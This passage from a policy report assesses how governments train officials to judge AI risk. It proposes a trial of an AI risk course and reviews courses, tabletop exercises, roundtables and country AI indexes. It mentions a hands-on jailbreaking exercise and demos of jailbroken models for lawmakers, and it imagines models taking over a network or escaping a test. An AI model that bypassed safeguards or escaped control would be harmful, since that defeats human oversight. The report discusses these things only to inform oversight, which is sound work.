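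Facts about AI also go out of date faster than findings about reminder letters. Hjort and colleagues checked for the letters up to two years after the session, and the findings the mayors had heard still held. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about 28-fold in two years. Under the Bayesian rule, officials should give an old test result less weight, even if the test was excellent, because it is a less precise guide to current models. A course that teaches how to read a test should stay useful for longer than one that teaches what the latest model can do.

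Experts also disagree about AI. The instructor in Brazil could tell officials that reminder letters raised tax payments by about 12%, and the researchers could later check how close officials' beliefs were to that figure. No such figure exists for the probability that people will lose control of AI. If one official says 1% and another says 20%, both can cite serious experts, and a researcher cannot mark either wrong.

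Finally, AI policymakers rarely have a past trial to copy. Reminder letters had been tested in several randomised trials before the mayors heard about them, but AI policy has "no clean historical analogies to lean on", as VoxDev puts it in a discussion of developing countries, where governments have even less evidence and tighter budgets. Nor would any government run a trial that released a dangerous model in a random half of its cities.

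The Pakistani course reduced the amount officials were willing to pay for correlational data by a third to a half. This is sensible when a randomised trial is available, but an official who has learned to look for such trials may dismiss the laboratory tests, modelling and expert judgement behind most warnings about future AI. The danger may be small, because the trained officials did not lose respect for qualitative evidence or the advice of senior colleagues. A similar course on AI risk should still teach what weaker kinds of evidence can establish.

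### A trial of an AI risk course

A trial can avoid much of the disagreement among experts by measuring how officials reason from evidence instead of which conclusion they reach. Suppose a government recruits officials who brief ministers, regulate companies or manage security, and randomly assigns half of those in each department to a two-day course on reading AI evaluations and assessing risk. The other half take an equally long course on using AI at work, and take the risk course after the trial. Since both groups learn something about AI, a difference between them should reflect what the risk course teaches about risk.

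Every official takes one test before the course and another six months later. Each test contains two invented dossiers on unreleased models, in random order. One dossier presents strong evidence that a model is dangerous, as it took over a company network in all 12 attempts while a security team tried to stop it. The other sounds just as alarming, but its evidence is weaker, as the model succeeded in two of three attempts on an undefended network. For each dossier, the official writes a one-page briefing and recommends a response on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (keep the model off the market).

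The researchers could use four outcome measures, and should name the main one in public before they start:

- **Quality of the briefings (main outcome).** Two markers who do not know which course the official took give each briefing up to 20 points. They look for the possible harm, a likelihood and severity with a range, the main caveats, a response that fits, and what would change the recommendation.
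- **Response to the strength of evidence.** This is the official's rating for the strong dossier minus the rating for the weak one. A course that merely frightens people raises both ratings and leaves the gap unchanged.
- **Forecasts.** Officials give probabilities for events that will be settled within six months, such as whether any model will beat a particular public test. The researchers square the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Giving 70% to something that happens scores 0.09.
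- **Work on the job.** The markers compare briefings the officials wrote at work with the original test reports, and count the important caveats that are missing.

The markers can disagree about how dangerous AI is, because experts on both sides can accept that three attempts prove little and that it matters whether anyone was defending the network.

For two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is:

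n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. An effect of 0.3 would move an average official above about 62% of the control group, which seems a reasonable minimum for two days of work. With d = 0.3, the formula gives 175 officials per group.

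If scores on the first test correlate at 0.6 with scores on the second, adjusting for them reduces the required sample by 36%. If only 90% of officials attend their course, as in Pakistan, the average difference shrinks and the sample must be 23% larger. If 20% never take the final test, the researchers must recruit 25% more people.

| Smallest effect to detect | Officials needed, basic formula | After adjusting for the first test | Also allowing for absence and dropout |
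|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 126 | 82 | 126 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 350 | 224 | 346 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 786 | 504 | 776 |

About 350 officials would therefore be enough to detect an effect of 0.3. This is feasible for a large government, since the British training that Wallich helped develop has already reached more than 400 civil servants. A small country could pool its officials with its neighbours'.

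Attendance affects the required sample size more than any other factor. If the course were optional and only 37.9% came, as with the Brazilian mayors, the trial would need about seven times as many people as with full attendance. Departments should therefore make both courses compulsory for those who sign up. Colleagues may also share what they learn, which would hide part of the effect. To prevent this, the researchers could assign whole teams to the same course. With five officials per team and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' scores, they would need about 485 people instead of 346.

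The same officials could help test how to present results. A random half would read "3 of 10 attempts succeeded", and the other half would read "30%, with a likely range of 7% to 65%". The researchers could then compare how far each group's estimates moved, as Vivalt and Coville did with development programmes. This test needs no course, so a government that could not spare its staff for two days could run it by email.

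## Training courses, exercises and roundtables: what their records show

Hundreds of thousands of government officials have already enrolled in AI courses, and smaller numbers have attended demonstrations, crisis exercises and closed meetings. Most of the evidence on whether these courses and events work comes from their organisers, who usually publish attendance figures and sometimes report whether participants enjoyed them.

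This evidence can show that participants liked the event, learned something, worked differently afterwards, or made better decisions. Corporate trainers use a similar four-level scale, which the American professor Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. An official can enjoy a course on AI and cyberattacks, pass its quiz, start adding AI to every risk register, and still give the minister bad advice.

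### Short courses

Most short courses combine lectures with group discussion and aim to teach officials enough to ask good questions. In December 2024, 35 Californian policymakers spent a day with AI researchers at Stanford University, according to Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers*. A year later, the Dutch foreign policy institute Clingendael ran a four-day online course for officials from Southeast Asia on civilian and military AI, disinformation and the use of AI in diplomacy (Clingendael, 2026).

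A course's title can be a poor guide to its content. In January 2026, APCICT, a UN training centre, held a three-day course in Manila at the request of the Philippine Senate. The course, *AI Essentials for Policymakers and Civil Servants* (APCICT, 2026), was subtitled "An Approach to Governance", but one of its two main subjects was prompt engineering (writing instructions that get good results from a model), which is a skill for using AI rather than for judging its risks.

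Online courses reach far more people. By July 2025, more than 62,000 people from 125 countries had enrolled in the Government AI Campus's free courses, according to Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus In Action* (2025). On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending a course at 8.6 out of 10. In May 2026, Apolitical (2026) reported that 500,000 public servants were in training. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that InnovateUS, the nonprofit she founded, had trained over 125,000 public servants in AI, innovation and public engagement in a year.

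The United Arab Emirates made one of Apolitical's courses compulsory for its 54,000 federal employees, but two months later 50.5% of those enrolled had completed it. Apolitical's advertised figure of 100,000 public servants in the campus's first phase includes every visitor who used its tools or content.

The National University of Singapore's *AI, Ethics and Governance for Leaders* (2025) is one of the few evaluations that organisers have made public. In it, twenty participants rated part of a three-day course. They gave a visit to the university's centre for educational AI an average of 4.50 out of 5 for relevance and its speaker 4.65 for effectiveness, and nobody chose a rating below "good". Organisers can learn little about what to improve from ratings so close to the maximum, and the ratings do not measure what participants learned.

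The clearest claim that a course changed people's work concerns the use of AI. In Malaysia, 91% of 270 officers in the AI At Work scheme reported saving an average of 3.25 hours a week, according to Twentytwo13's *Malaysian govt upskills 200 ‘Change Ambassadors’ in Gen AI tools*. The government then decided to extend the scheme to 445,000 officers. But the officers estimated the savings themselves, and checking a model's answers less carefully also saves time.

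### Demonstrations and briefings

Some organisers let officials watch a model's safeguards fail, since people may remember that better than a lecture. AI Safety Asia, which trains officials in the region, offers a morning session for parliamentarians and their staff that includes a hands-on "jailbreaking" exercise, in which participants get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The session is meant to help them learn what drives AI's rapid growth, understand enough technical language to connect it with safety risks, apply foreign governance frameworks to their own laws, and recognise harms to their constituents. It has 90 minutes of introduction and discussion, followed by 105 minutes of group work and conclusions.

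Three and a quarter hours is short for a session that covers so much. The exercise can probably teach legislators that safeguards can fail, which is useful to know when a company cites its safeguards as a reason not to regulate. But someone who gets round one chatbot's safeguards during the session may conclude that all safeguards are worthless, even though AISI's testers needed much longer with some newer models than with older ones. AI Safety Asia's outline of the session contains no results, so it is unclear which lesson participants learn. The trainers could find out by asking them, before and after the session, how long an expert would need to defeat the safeguards of several models that AISI has tested.

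Members of the US Congress have seen similar demonstrations. In April 2026, researchers from the counterterrorism research centre NCITE gave members and staff of both parties a closed-door session on models without safeguards, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). The University of Nebraska at Omaha leads NCITE, and the Department of Homeland Security funds it. NCITE held another session on Capitol Hill in September (NCITE, 2026). The nonprofit CivAI has shown its own demonstrations to NIST staff, state lawmakers and police, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*.

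Developers also brief legislators. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the same House committee behind closed doors. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A company knows its model best, but it also chooses which abilities to show. A committee could ask a government tester to attend and suggest a task of its own.

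García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes briefings by the campaign group ControlAI. Between late 2024 and May 2025, she met more than 70 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures, usually with a colleague. About 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Their offices had little time to learn more, since an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems.

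García Martínez pays more attention to what politicians do after a meeting than to what they say about it, because they are polite and will rarely tell a visitor that it wasted their time. One in three of the lawmakers briefed publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems. Public support is better evidence of an effect than a satisfaction score. But it measures persuasion, so a lawmaker who understood the briefing and rejected its conclusion would count as a failure.

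A written scientific briefing can describe AI risks without campaigning for a policy. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the report by Bengio and colleagues. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and neither they nor the report endorse any particular policy, so governments that disagree about regulation can use the same description of the risks. However, a long document doesn't give a busy minister the chance to ask basic questions, and the lawmakers García Martínez met valued being able to ask "silly questions".

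### Fellowships

A fellowship brings in people who already have technical skills and teaches them how government works. TechCongress has placed early- and mid-career technologists in congressional offices and committees since 2015. The fellows write briefings and help draft legislation alongside regular staff, and the programme's organisers hope that some will stay.

TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the 130 fellows placed by December 2025, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff. One 2025 fellow now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls, and another advises the Senate's homeland security committee on emerging technology. TechCongress' *Our impact* credits fellows with helping to organise the Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and with "driving enactment" of a ban on imports from Xinjiang. The fellows clearly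 took part in serious work, but many people contribute to any law, and it is impossible to tell what would have happened without the fellows.

The 35 might also have found government jobs anyway. In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) examined this problem in four other American fellowship programmes, none of them about AI. They followed 2,141 people, all either fellows or finalists who did not become fellows. They compared how each group's employment had changed since before the fellowship, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups.

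In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to work in government. The gap shrank over time but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. However, 57% of the finalists worked in government at some point. Many fellows would therefore have done so without the programme, and counting every former fellow in government as a success overstates its effect.

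If interviewers were good at spotting who would stay, some of the 30 points is due to their selection rather than the fellowship. Still, the effect is large and lasting enough to be hard to dismiss, and it is the best evidence for any format in this section. It shows that fellowships change who works in government, but it doesn't show whether the government then makes better decisions.

### Tabletop exercises

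*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three tabletop exercises that RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila ran for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each session, between 15 and 20 officials played members of a cabinet and talked through their decisions in an invented crisis.

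In the first round, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the developer, so it had some influence over the company, but acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national champion. In the second round, a competitor let anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the government's influence over the first developer no longer helped much.

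The officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They could not decide which systems to protect first, because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed each system was. They also found broad warnings less useful than specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations, which is a fair criticism of the open letter Kendall and Jarvis sent to business leaders in April.

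The exercises also led participants to call for independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks. The recommendation is sensible, but the exercise is weak evidence for it, because the imaginary government had no trustworthy way to test the model and AISI, which helped design the exercise, does such testing itself. The arguments about what counted as a crisis are more informative because they arose from the officials' own behaviour.

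Repeating an exercise makes it easier to separate common problems from the habits of one group. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran a scenario about an AI-generated virus ten times, with a total of 119 participants. If eight of ten groups got stuck at the same point, one dominant participant would be an unlikely cause, but the way the scenario was written could still be responsible.

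Exercises can also produce a plan. In June 2024, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated AI security incident at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA, the cyber agency that organised the exercise, wanted to find weaknesses in incident plans and in how companies and governments share information, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* reports that the lessons fed into a playbook for such incidents, which CISA published in January 2025.

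### Two closed meetings

Roundtables are usually less structured than courses and exercises. On 28 May 2025 ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations met behind closed doors in Singapore. Technical experts briefed them on safety research into building trustworthy systems, evaluating their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Participants then discussed practical measures such as incident reporting and help for small states with few resources.

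Josephine Teo, the minister who chaired the roundtable, published its conclusions in the *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Participants agreed that the meeting had been valuable, that AI risks needed more research, and that a list of research priorities from another Singaporean conference was important. The summary contains no commitments, deadlines or disagreements. The private conversation may have been more useful than the public record suggests, since a host's summary is likely to be polite.

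The dialogue held from 11 to 13 May 2026 at Wilton Park, an agency of the British Foreign Office that hosts policy discussions, produced a much longer record. Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026) describes participants from Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, together with international organisations, companies, academics and civil society, but does not give their number. They discussed readiness, risk, skills and regulation, and then divided into four groups to draft roadmaps. The result was four priority actions:

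- Write a "trust playbook" on how governments should design AI services and talk to citizens about them, including when something goes wrong.
- Build a shared repository of AI projects that worked and projects that failed.
- Train officials in AI governance, procurement and leadership, with universities and international bodies.
- Find new ways to pay for computing and other infrastructure, for example by pooling money within a region.

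American and British auditors have complained that nobody collects the lessons of government AI projects, and the repository would collect them. But the dialogue was mainly about using AI, and none of the four actions concerns testing frontier models.

Google was a partner in the event and in an earlier one described in Wilton Park's *Successfully Harnessing AI in Africa*. The discussion built partly on a study Google had commissioned from the consultancy PwC, which forecast large benefits from AI in government by 2035. Participants also heard about Google's "AI Sprinters" framework, which has four pillars: cloud-first policies, skills, modern data systems and "enabling regulation". The event's conclusions recommend the same four, but with "risk-based" instead of "enabling" regulation. Google sells cloud computing, and the report credits a Google employee as a collaborator.

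This looks like the agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned most often. The influence is easiest to see in the choice of subject. Highlights from the dialogue describe the risk of not adopting AI as "comparable to the risks of deployment", without giving figures for either. But the influence did not control the whole outcome, since the recommendations include binding rules for high-risk uses, contracts that let governments change suppliers, and smaller local models that would reduce dependence on companies like Google.

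### The cases on the four-level scale

The table shows the highest level for which each organiser or researcher has published evidence, however weak.

| Case | Published result | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Asia's parliamentary session | None | None |
| Wilton Park dialogue | Four priority actions, not yet results | None |
| Singapore's ministerial roundtable | Participants agreed it was valuable | Liked it |
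| National University of Singapore course | 4.50 and 4.65 out of 5 from 20 people | Liked it |
| Apolitical's online courses | 8.6 out of 10, plus a few participants' stories | Liked it; worked differently in single cases |
| RAND Europe exercises | Gaps that 45–60 officials identified | Learned something |
| CISA exercise | An incident playbook | Worked differently, if agencies use it |
| Malaysia's AI At Work | 91% of 270 reported saving time | Worked differently, by their own account |
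| ControlAI briefings | One in three lawmakers backed its campaign | Worked differently |
| TechCongress | 35 of 130 fellows became staff | Worked differently |

None of these records contains evidence that anyone made a better decision about AI risk. The Pakistani training trials came closer because they tracked funding decisions, but those decisions were not about AI risk. The lack of evidence may have more to do with how hard such effects are to measure than with the quality of the programmes. For example, a roundtable might prevent a bad decision three years later without anyone knowing.

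Learning is much easier to measure, yet surprisingly few organisers try. A ten-minute test before and after a course would be enough to start with. With 20 participants, it would reliably detect only fairly large average gains, of about 0.6 standard deviations of the individual changes or more, but a course that produces smaller gains is probably not worth three days of senior officials' time.

### Who comes, who pays and how long it lasts

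People who volunteer for a course are often the ones who need it least. One success story in Apolitical's report is about an Emirati data specialist who was already studying for a master's degree in AI. Compulsory courses avoid this problem, but the Emirati completion rate suggests that many people don't finish them, at least in the first two months. García Martínez had some success with cold emails to parliamentarians who had shown no interest in AI, although she still met only those who accepted. Volunteers may be worth training because they become the people colleagues ask for help, but their results will look better than everyone else's would.

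Funding is a harder problem, because Google.org, Google's charitable arm, pays for much of the Government AI Campus. In a statement from Apolitical (2025), a Google vice-president linked the training to realising "the benefits of AI". Apolitical's introductory course does cover risks, and an academic reviewed it. The emphasis on using AI also reflects what officials ask for, since 2,757 people registered for campus events on using AI tools at work, compared with 845 for events on lessons in regulation from around the world. But a funder can still influence the training by choosing which courses to pay for.

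Some organisers try to guard against donor influence. According to RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which relies partly on philanthropic gifts, donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. This rule is worth having, though outsiders must mostly trust that it is enforced. Campaign groups have interests too, but García Martínez reports that several of the people she met, especially MPs and their staff, found her briefings refreshing because technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits. Officials who hear from both campaigners and firms will get a more balanced picture, but they may remember the better speaker. A government could avoid much of this problem by funding a few AI risk courses itself, which would cost very little compared with AISI's budget.

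Knowledge of AI also goes out of date. The course that became compulsory in the Emirates in 2025 dates from September 2023. Its explanation of what AI is may still hold, but any examples of what models can't do are probably out of date. García Martínez keeps about 80% of her pitch the same and advises against building it around current events. Invented scenarios can stay relevant. Three weeks after Shamir and colleagues published their scenario, the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 made the scenario's second round look realistic.

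Finally, trained people leave. Linos and colleagues' results are reassuring about fellows, but political decisions can undo such gains. In February 2025, President Trump ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows, one of the four programmes they studied. The staff cuts at CISA may also have removed officials who took part in its exercise. The state may lose little when someone moves to another agency, because they take their skills with them. It loses more when they leave government, which is a reason to write down what an exercise revealed and to repeat the exercise every year or two.

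### Contacts for a crisis

Roundtables can build relationships between people who may need each other in an emergency, which an individual online course can't do. AI Safety Asia (2026) and two partners discussed this at a session on crisis diplomacy in Delhi in February. In one of their scenarios, an autonomous system runs in one country, is operated from a data centre in another and causes harm in a third. Officials in all three would need to find out quickly whether they were dealing with an accident, an attack or a false report.

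Participants at the session thought governments already knew how to cooperate in crises, as they had during pandemics and cyberattacks. AI governance lacks working channels between technical evaluators. A regulator who trusts a counterpart can "pick up the phone" and compare evidence before anyone escalates. Officials are more likely to admit uncertainty to someone they know, and to believe that person's answer.

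A closed meeting is an efficient way to begin, because eighteen delegations form 153 possible pairs (18 × 17 ÷ 2) and arranging a separate visit for each would take years. Privacy also helps people be honest. Apolitical reports that senior officials often seem confident about AI in public but are unsure in private where to start, and they are unlikely to admit that in a recorded lecture.

However, it may be more useful to introduce testers to each other than to introduce ministers, who change jobs often. If a model escapes from a test overnight, a tester in London needs the phone number of a tester in Singapore. Joint work is likely to build stronger ties between testers than a day of speeches. AISI and the American center assessed Kimi K3 quickly, which would have been difficult for two teams that had never worked together. Tabletop exercises can also help if the organisers invite people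 from several countries instead of running a separate session in each.

Organisers could test whether the contacts made at a roundtable work. Before the meeting, and again six months later, they could send each participant an invented incident without warning and time how long the participant takes to reach the right person in another country. If the average falls from, say, nine hours to one, the meeting was probably worth its cost. Another drill after two years would show whether the contacts still work after participants have changed jobs.

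## Country indexes and policy databases

A country index can score almost every government in the world, while records of courses and exercises each cover a single programme. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indexes of AI adoption from indexes of AI governance. Two of the three indexes described here, from Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), are in the adoption group.

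### How three indexes score countries

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled the latest Government AI Readiness Index for Oxford Insights, a consultancy that also advises some of the governments it ranks. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the Global Index on Responsible AI and summarised the second edition in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The IMF explains the method for its own index in *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*.

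| | Government AI Readiness Index | Global Index on Responsible AI | AI Preparedness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest edition | 2025, corrected in January 2026 | July 2026 | 2023 data, revised in December 2024 |
| Countries | 195 | 135 | 174 |
| Subject | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public | Commitments to responsible AI and whether governments carry them out | How ready an economy is to adopt AI |
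| Structure | 69 indicators in six pillars | Three pillars: AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions | Four equally weighted dimensions |
| Evidence | Policy documents and economic measures | More than 68,000 data points from 135 local experts | Statistics and opinion surveys from eight institutions |

The IMF's method is the simplest. Its economists rescale each indicator so that the worst country gets 0 and the best gets 1:

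score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If 60 in 100 people use the internet in one country, and the lowest and highest figures for any country are 10 and 100, the country scores (60 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 0.56. The economists then average the indicators within each dimension and average the four dimensions. A score therefore shows where a country stands relative to others, and would stay the same if every country improved by the same amount.

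The IMF's indicators include fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the post and tariff rates. The dimension closest to risk management, "regulation and ethics", combines an opinion survey on how well the law adapts to digital business with general measures of government effectiveness and accountability. A country could get full marks on this dimension without employing anyone who can test an AI model. If the IMF counts the indicators as it lists them, the opinion survey makes up about an eighth of the whole score, compared with a fortieth for telephone lines, because its dimension has so few indicators.

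The IMF advises against using its AI Preparedness Index for rankings, partly because much of it is based on perceptions. *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, published by the Indian government's AI portal, IndiaAI, nevertheless reported that India ranked 72nd.

### Kenya's readiness score

The Oxford Insights index is easier to break down into its components because Iida and colleagues publish every country's score on each pillar. The reconstructed weights below reproduce the published totals for the United States, France, Britain, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Uruguay and Peru to within 0.01 points.

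| Pillar | What it covers | Kenya's score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | National AI policy, money for it, international cooperation | 69.00 | 10% | 6.9 |
| AI infrastructure | Computing power, networks, data | 39.17 | 25% | 9.8 |
| Governance | Principles, rules, help with compliance | 70.63 | 15% | 10.6 |
| Public sector adoption | Digital policy, online services, trials of AI | 62.14 | 15% | 9.3 |
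| Development and diffusion | AI companies, research, skilled people | 35.48 | 25% | 8.9 |
| Resilience | Handling social, economic, environmental and security risks | 70.74 | 10% | 7.1 |
| Total | | | 100% | 52.6 |

Kenya ranks 68th overall but 18th on resilience, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands. Under the index's weights, a perfect resilience score would raise it only to 65th, while matching South Africa's infrastructure would raise it to 57th. A government that wanted to improve its rank would do better to buy computing power than to hire people who assess risks, especially since monitoring new security risks is only one part of the resilience pillar.

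The resilience score is also a poor guide to which countries can examine a frontier model. Singapore led all three international joint tests and Kenya ran no models in any of them, yet Singapore's resilience score of 76.42 is less than six points higher than Kenya's.

### The gap between rich and emerging economies

On the IMF's scale from 0 to 1, advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32, according to Vota (2026). On the responsible AI index, which is scored out of 100, countries in the Global North average 55 and those in the Global South 27. Africa has the lowest regional average, at 22. Oxford Insights gives North America 81.51 (covering only two countries), Western Europe 64.42, and Latin America and the Caribbean 35.20.

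Some of this gap follows from the choice of indicators. Secure internet servers, broadband and research spending all cost money, so an index built on them will mostly rank rich countries first. The IMF's averages are good evidence that low-income countries would find it harder to adopt AI, but much weaker evidence that officials there are worse at judging its risks. A World Bank blog post partly corrects for wealth by comparing each country's IMF score with the score expected from the sophistication of its economy, and attributes higher-than-expected scores to deliberate policy. That may be right, but errors in the data would also make some countries score higher than expected.

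In the pillar scores from Iida and colleagues, Rwanda rates slightly higher than Singapore on governance (78.75 to 78.30) but far lower on infrastructure (33.92 to 74.46) and on development and diffusion (29.36 to 64.15). An emerging economy can write principles and rules about as good as a rich country's within a year or two. Acquiring computers and specialists takes longer, and a government needs both to test a model.

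Many responsible AI frameworks are also non-binding, including 78% of those in the Global South and 42% in the Global North, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. Between the two editions of the Center's index, the average number of topics covered by a country's frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the South (88%) and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North (35%). The South grew faster in percentage terms, but the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Together, these figures imply that an average Southern country has binding rules on about one topic and an average Northern country on about six.

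The indexes rate some countries very differently. Singapore is 7th on the Oxford Insights index and has one of the IMF's highest scores (0.80), but it scores 45.21 on the responsible AI index, just below Nigeria's 45.93. Kyrgyzstan is second in Asia on the responsible AI index and 119th in the world on the Oxford index. These results are compatible, because the responsible AI index emphasises human rights commitments and the other two emphasise adoption. But ministers can choose which result to cite. A Nigerian minister could cite the country's 38th place on the responsible AI index, which Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* reported, and leave out its 70th place on the Oxford index.

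### Strategies without offices

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), national AI strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. In sub-Saharan Africa, Iida and colleagues count 29 countries with a strategy in place or on the way. Thirteen of the region's countries commit in their strategies to monitoring AI risks, but only four set out a detailed method for assessing them. That last figure is more informative about risk management than any of the rankings, though countries with a written method still need people to apply it.

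Publishing an AI strategy can raise a country's rank before the government carries it out. Jamaica rose from 122nd to 99th in the year it published one, and Iida and colleagues attribute part of the rise to the strategy. Egypt and Serbia both score 100 on policy capacity, while Switzerland scores 39. Few people would consider the Swiss state less capable, and its score may be lower because it has put less of its AI policy into the kinds of document that earn points.

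The responsible AI index deals with this problem better because its researchers looked separately for evidence that governments were carrying out their frameworks. They found it in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South. In Africa the share was about 66% for frameworks on labour and skills but only 20% for ethics and sustainability. A training scheme may be easier to start than an oversight body, and donors may be more willing to fund it. Rich countries fall short too, since most governments in the OECD's survey do not require a risk assessment before they deploy an AI system.

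Even evidence of implementation can be weak. The researchers counted budgets, monitoring systems and oversight bodies, but also consultations and programmes, which may involve a few people for a few weeks. They could also have missed an office that works without publishing anything. Each country had one local expert, so a strict expert may have lowered a country's score.

### Missing data

Countries with the weakest administrations often have the fewest statistics, which makes them hard to score in an index. In the December 2024 revision of its index, the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies because they had too little data. These included Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan, but also Taiwan, Macao and Puerto Rico, which are not poor.

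The IMF requires little data to score a country. It withdraws a score only if the country has data for less than a quarter of the indicators in at least one dimension. The innovation and economic integration dimension has six indicators, so two are enough. A country with data on only tariffs and bank lending in that dimension would still get a score, and it would look as reliable as Denmark's.

Another approach is to fill the gaps with estimates. *Data Critique*, from a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that the 2024 Oxford Insights index replaced missing values using data from countries in the same region and income group. This makes unusual countries look more like their peers. If a country is 20 points worse than its peers on every indicator and half of its data are missing, using the peers' average for the missing half makes it look only 10 points worse. The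 same method underrates countries that do better than their peers.

The 2025 edition ranks all seven states that the 2024 edition left out. Some of the newer scores are hard to believe. On development and diffusion, which covers AI companies, research and skilled people, Tuvalu scores 25.00 and Costa Rica 24.09. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants, so its score seems more likely to reflect thin data than real AI activity.

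Secrecy has a similar effect to poverty. Iida and colleagues think their index probably underrates China because outsiders can learn little about how its government uses AI. China scores 49.02 on public sector adoption, below Kenya. Oxford Insights invites governments to submit evidence for the next edition. This should fill some gaps, but mostly for governments with staff to spare.

Small errors can also move a country several places in the ranking. In December 2025 the Philippines ranked 49th with 57.76 points (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*). Oxford Insights then found mistakes in its data, and the country ranked 43rd in the corrected January table. Calculated with the reconstructed weights, the correction added less than three points. Scores are close in the middle of the table, where Romania, in 57th place, is less than one point ahead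 of Colombia, in 64th.

Year-to-year changes are even harder to interpret. In 2025 Oxford Insights replaced its index of governments' readiness to use AI in public services with one that covers the government's wider role. The old index had 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars. China rose from 23rd to 8th and Spain from 31st to 13th when the index changed. Both countries were active that year, but readers can't tell from the ranks how much of the rise came from the countries' own efforts and how much from the new method.

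### A database of 734 policy instruments

Researchers can avoid the problem of weights by counting policies. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, counts 734 AI policy instruments from 2011 to 2024, covering 78 countries and regional organisations. It focuses on instruments that deal with safety and alignment (making AI systems behave in line with human values). The database includes recommendations, reports and voluntary promises as well as laws and national strategies, and some of the documents come from companies and nonprofits.

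| Region | Instruments | Share of all 734 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 299 | 41% |
| North America | 147 | 20% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 129 | 18% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 45 | 6% |
| Several regions or international | 38 | 5% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 35 | 5% |
| South Asia | 26 | 4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15 | 2% |

The United States has 131 instruments, nearly nine times as many as all of sub-Saharan Africa. Some of that difference is because many American companies publish AI principles, which do not add to the government's capacity.

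The Global South's share of new instruments rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024, but the Global South is defined here to include nearly all of Asia except Japan, South Korea and Israel, so China and the United Arab Emirates count towards it. Sub-Saharan Africa's instruments rose from 3 in 2015–19 to 12 in 2020–24, while Europe and Central Asia's rose from 134 to 160. The Igarapé Institute warns that the database may miss more policies from countries that publish them less openly, and that its 2024 figures may be incomplete.

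Only 24 of the 734 instruments are laws or binding agreements. Government programmes (283) and recommendations (224) make up more than two-thirds. The Igarapé Institute counted three comprehensive AI laws in force as of January 2025, in the European Union, China and Peru, together covering about 23% of the world's population. Peru's law is mainly meant to promote economic development and covers safety less. South Korea's AI Basic Act has since taken effect.

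Policy databases are useful for finding policies to copy, but their totals are a poor measure of government capacity. The EU's AI Act, with an office that can fine companies and recall models, counts as one instrument, the same as a company's promise to be ethical.

### Does a clean record mean safety?

Documents are a poor measure of capacity, and a low number of AI incidents may not show that a government is managing the risks well either. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that it may only show that failures stay out of public view.

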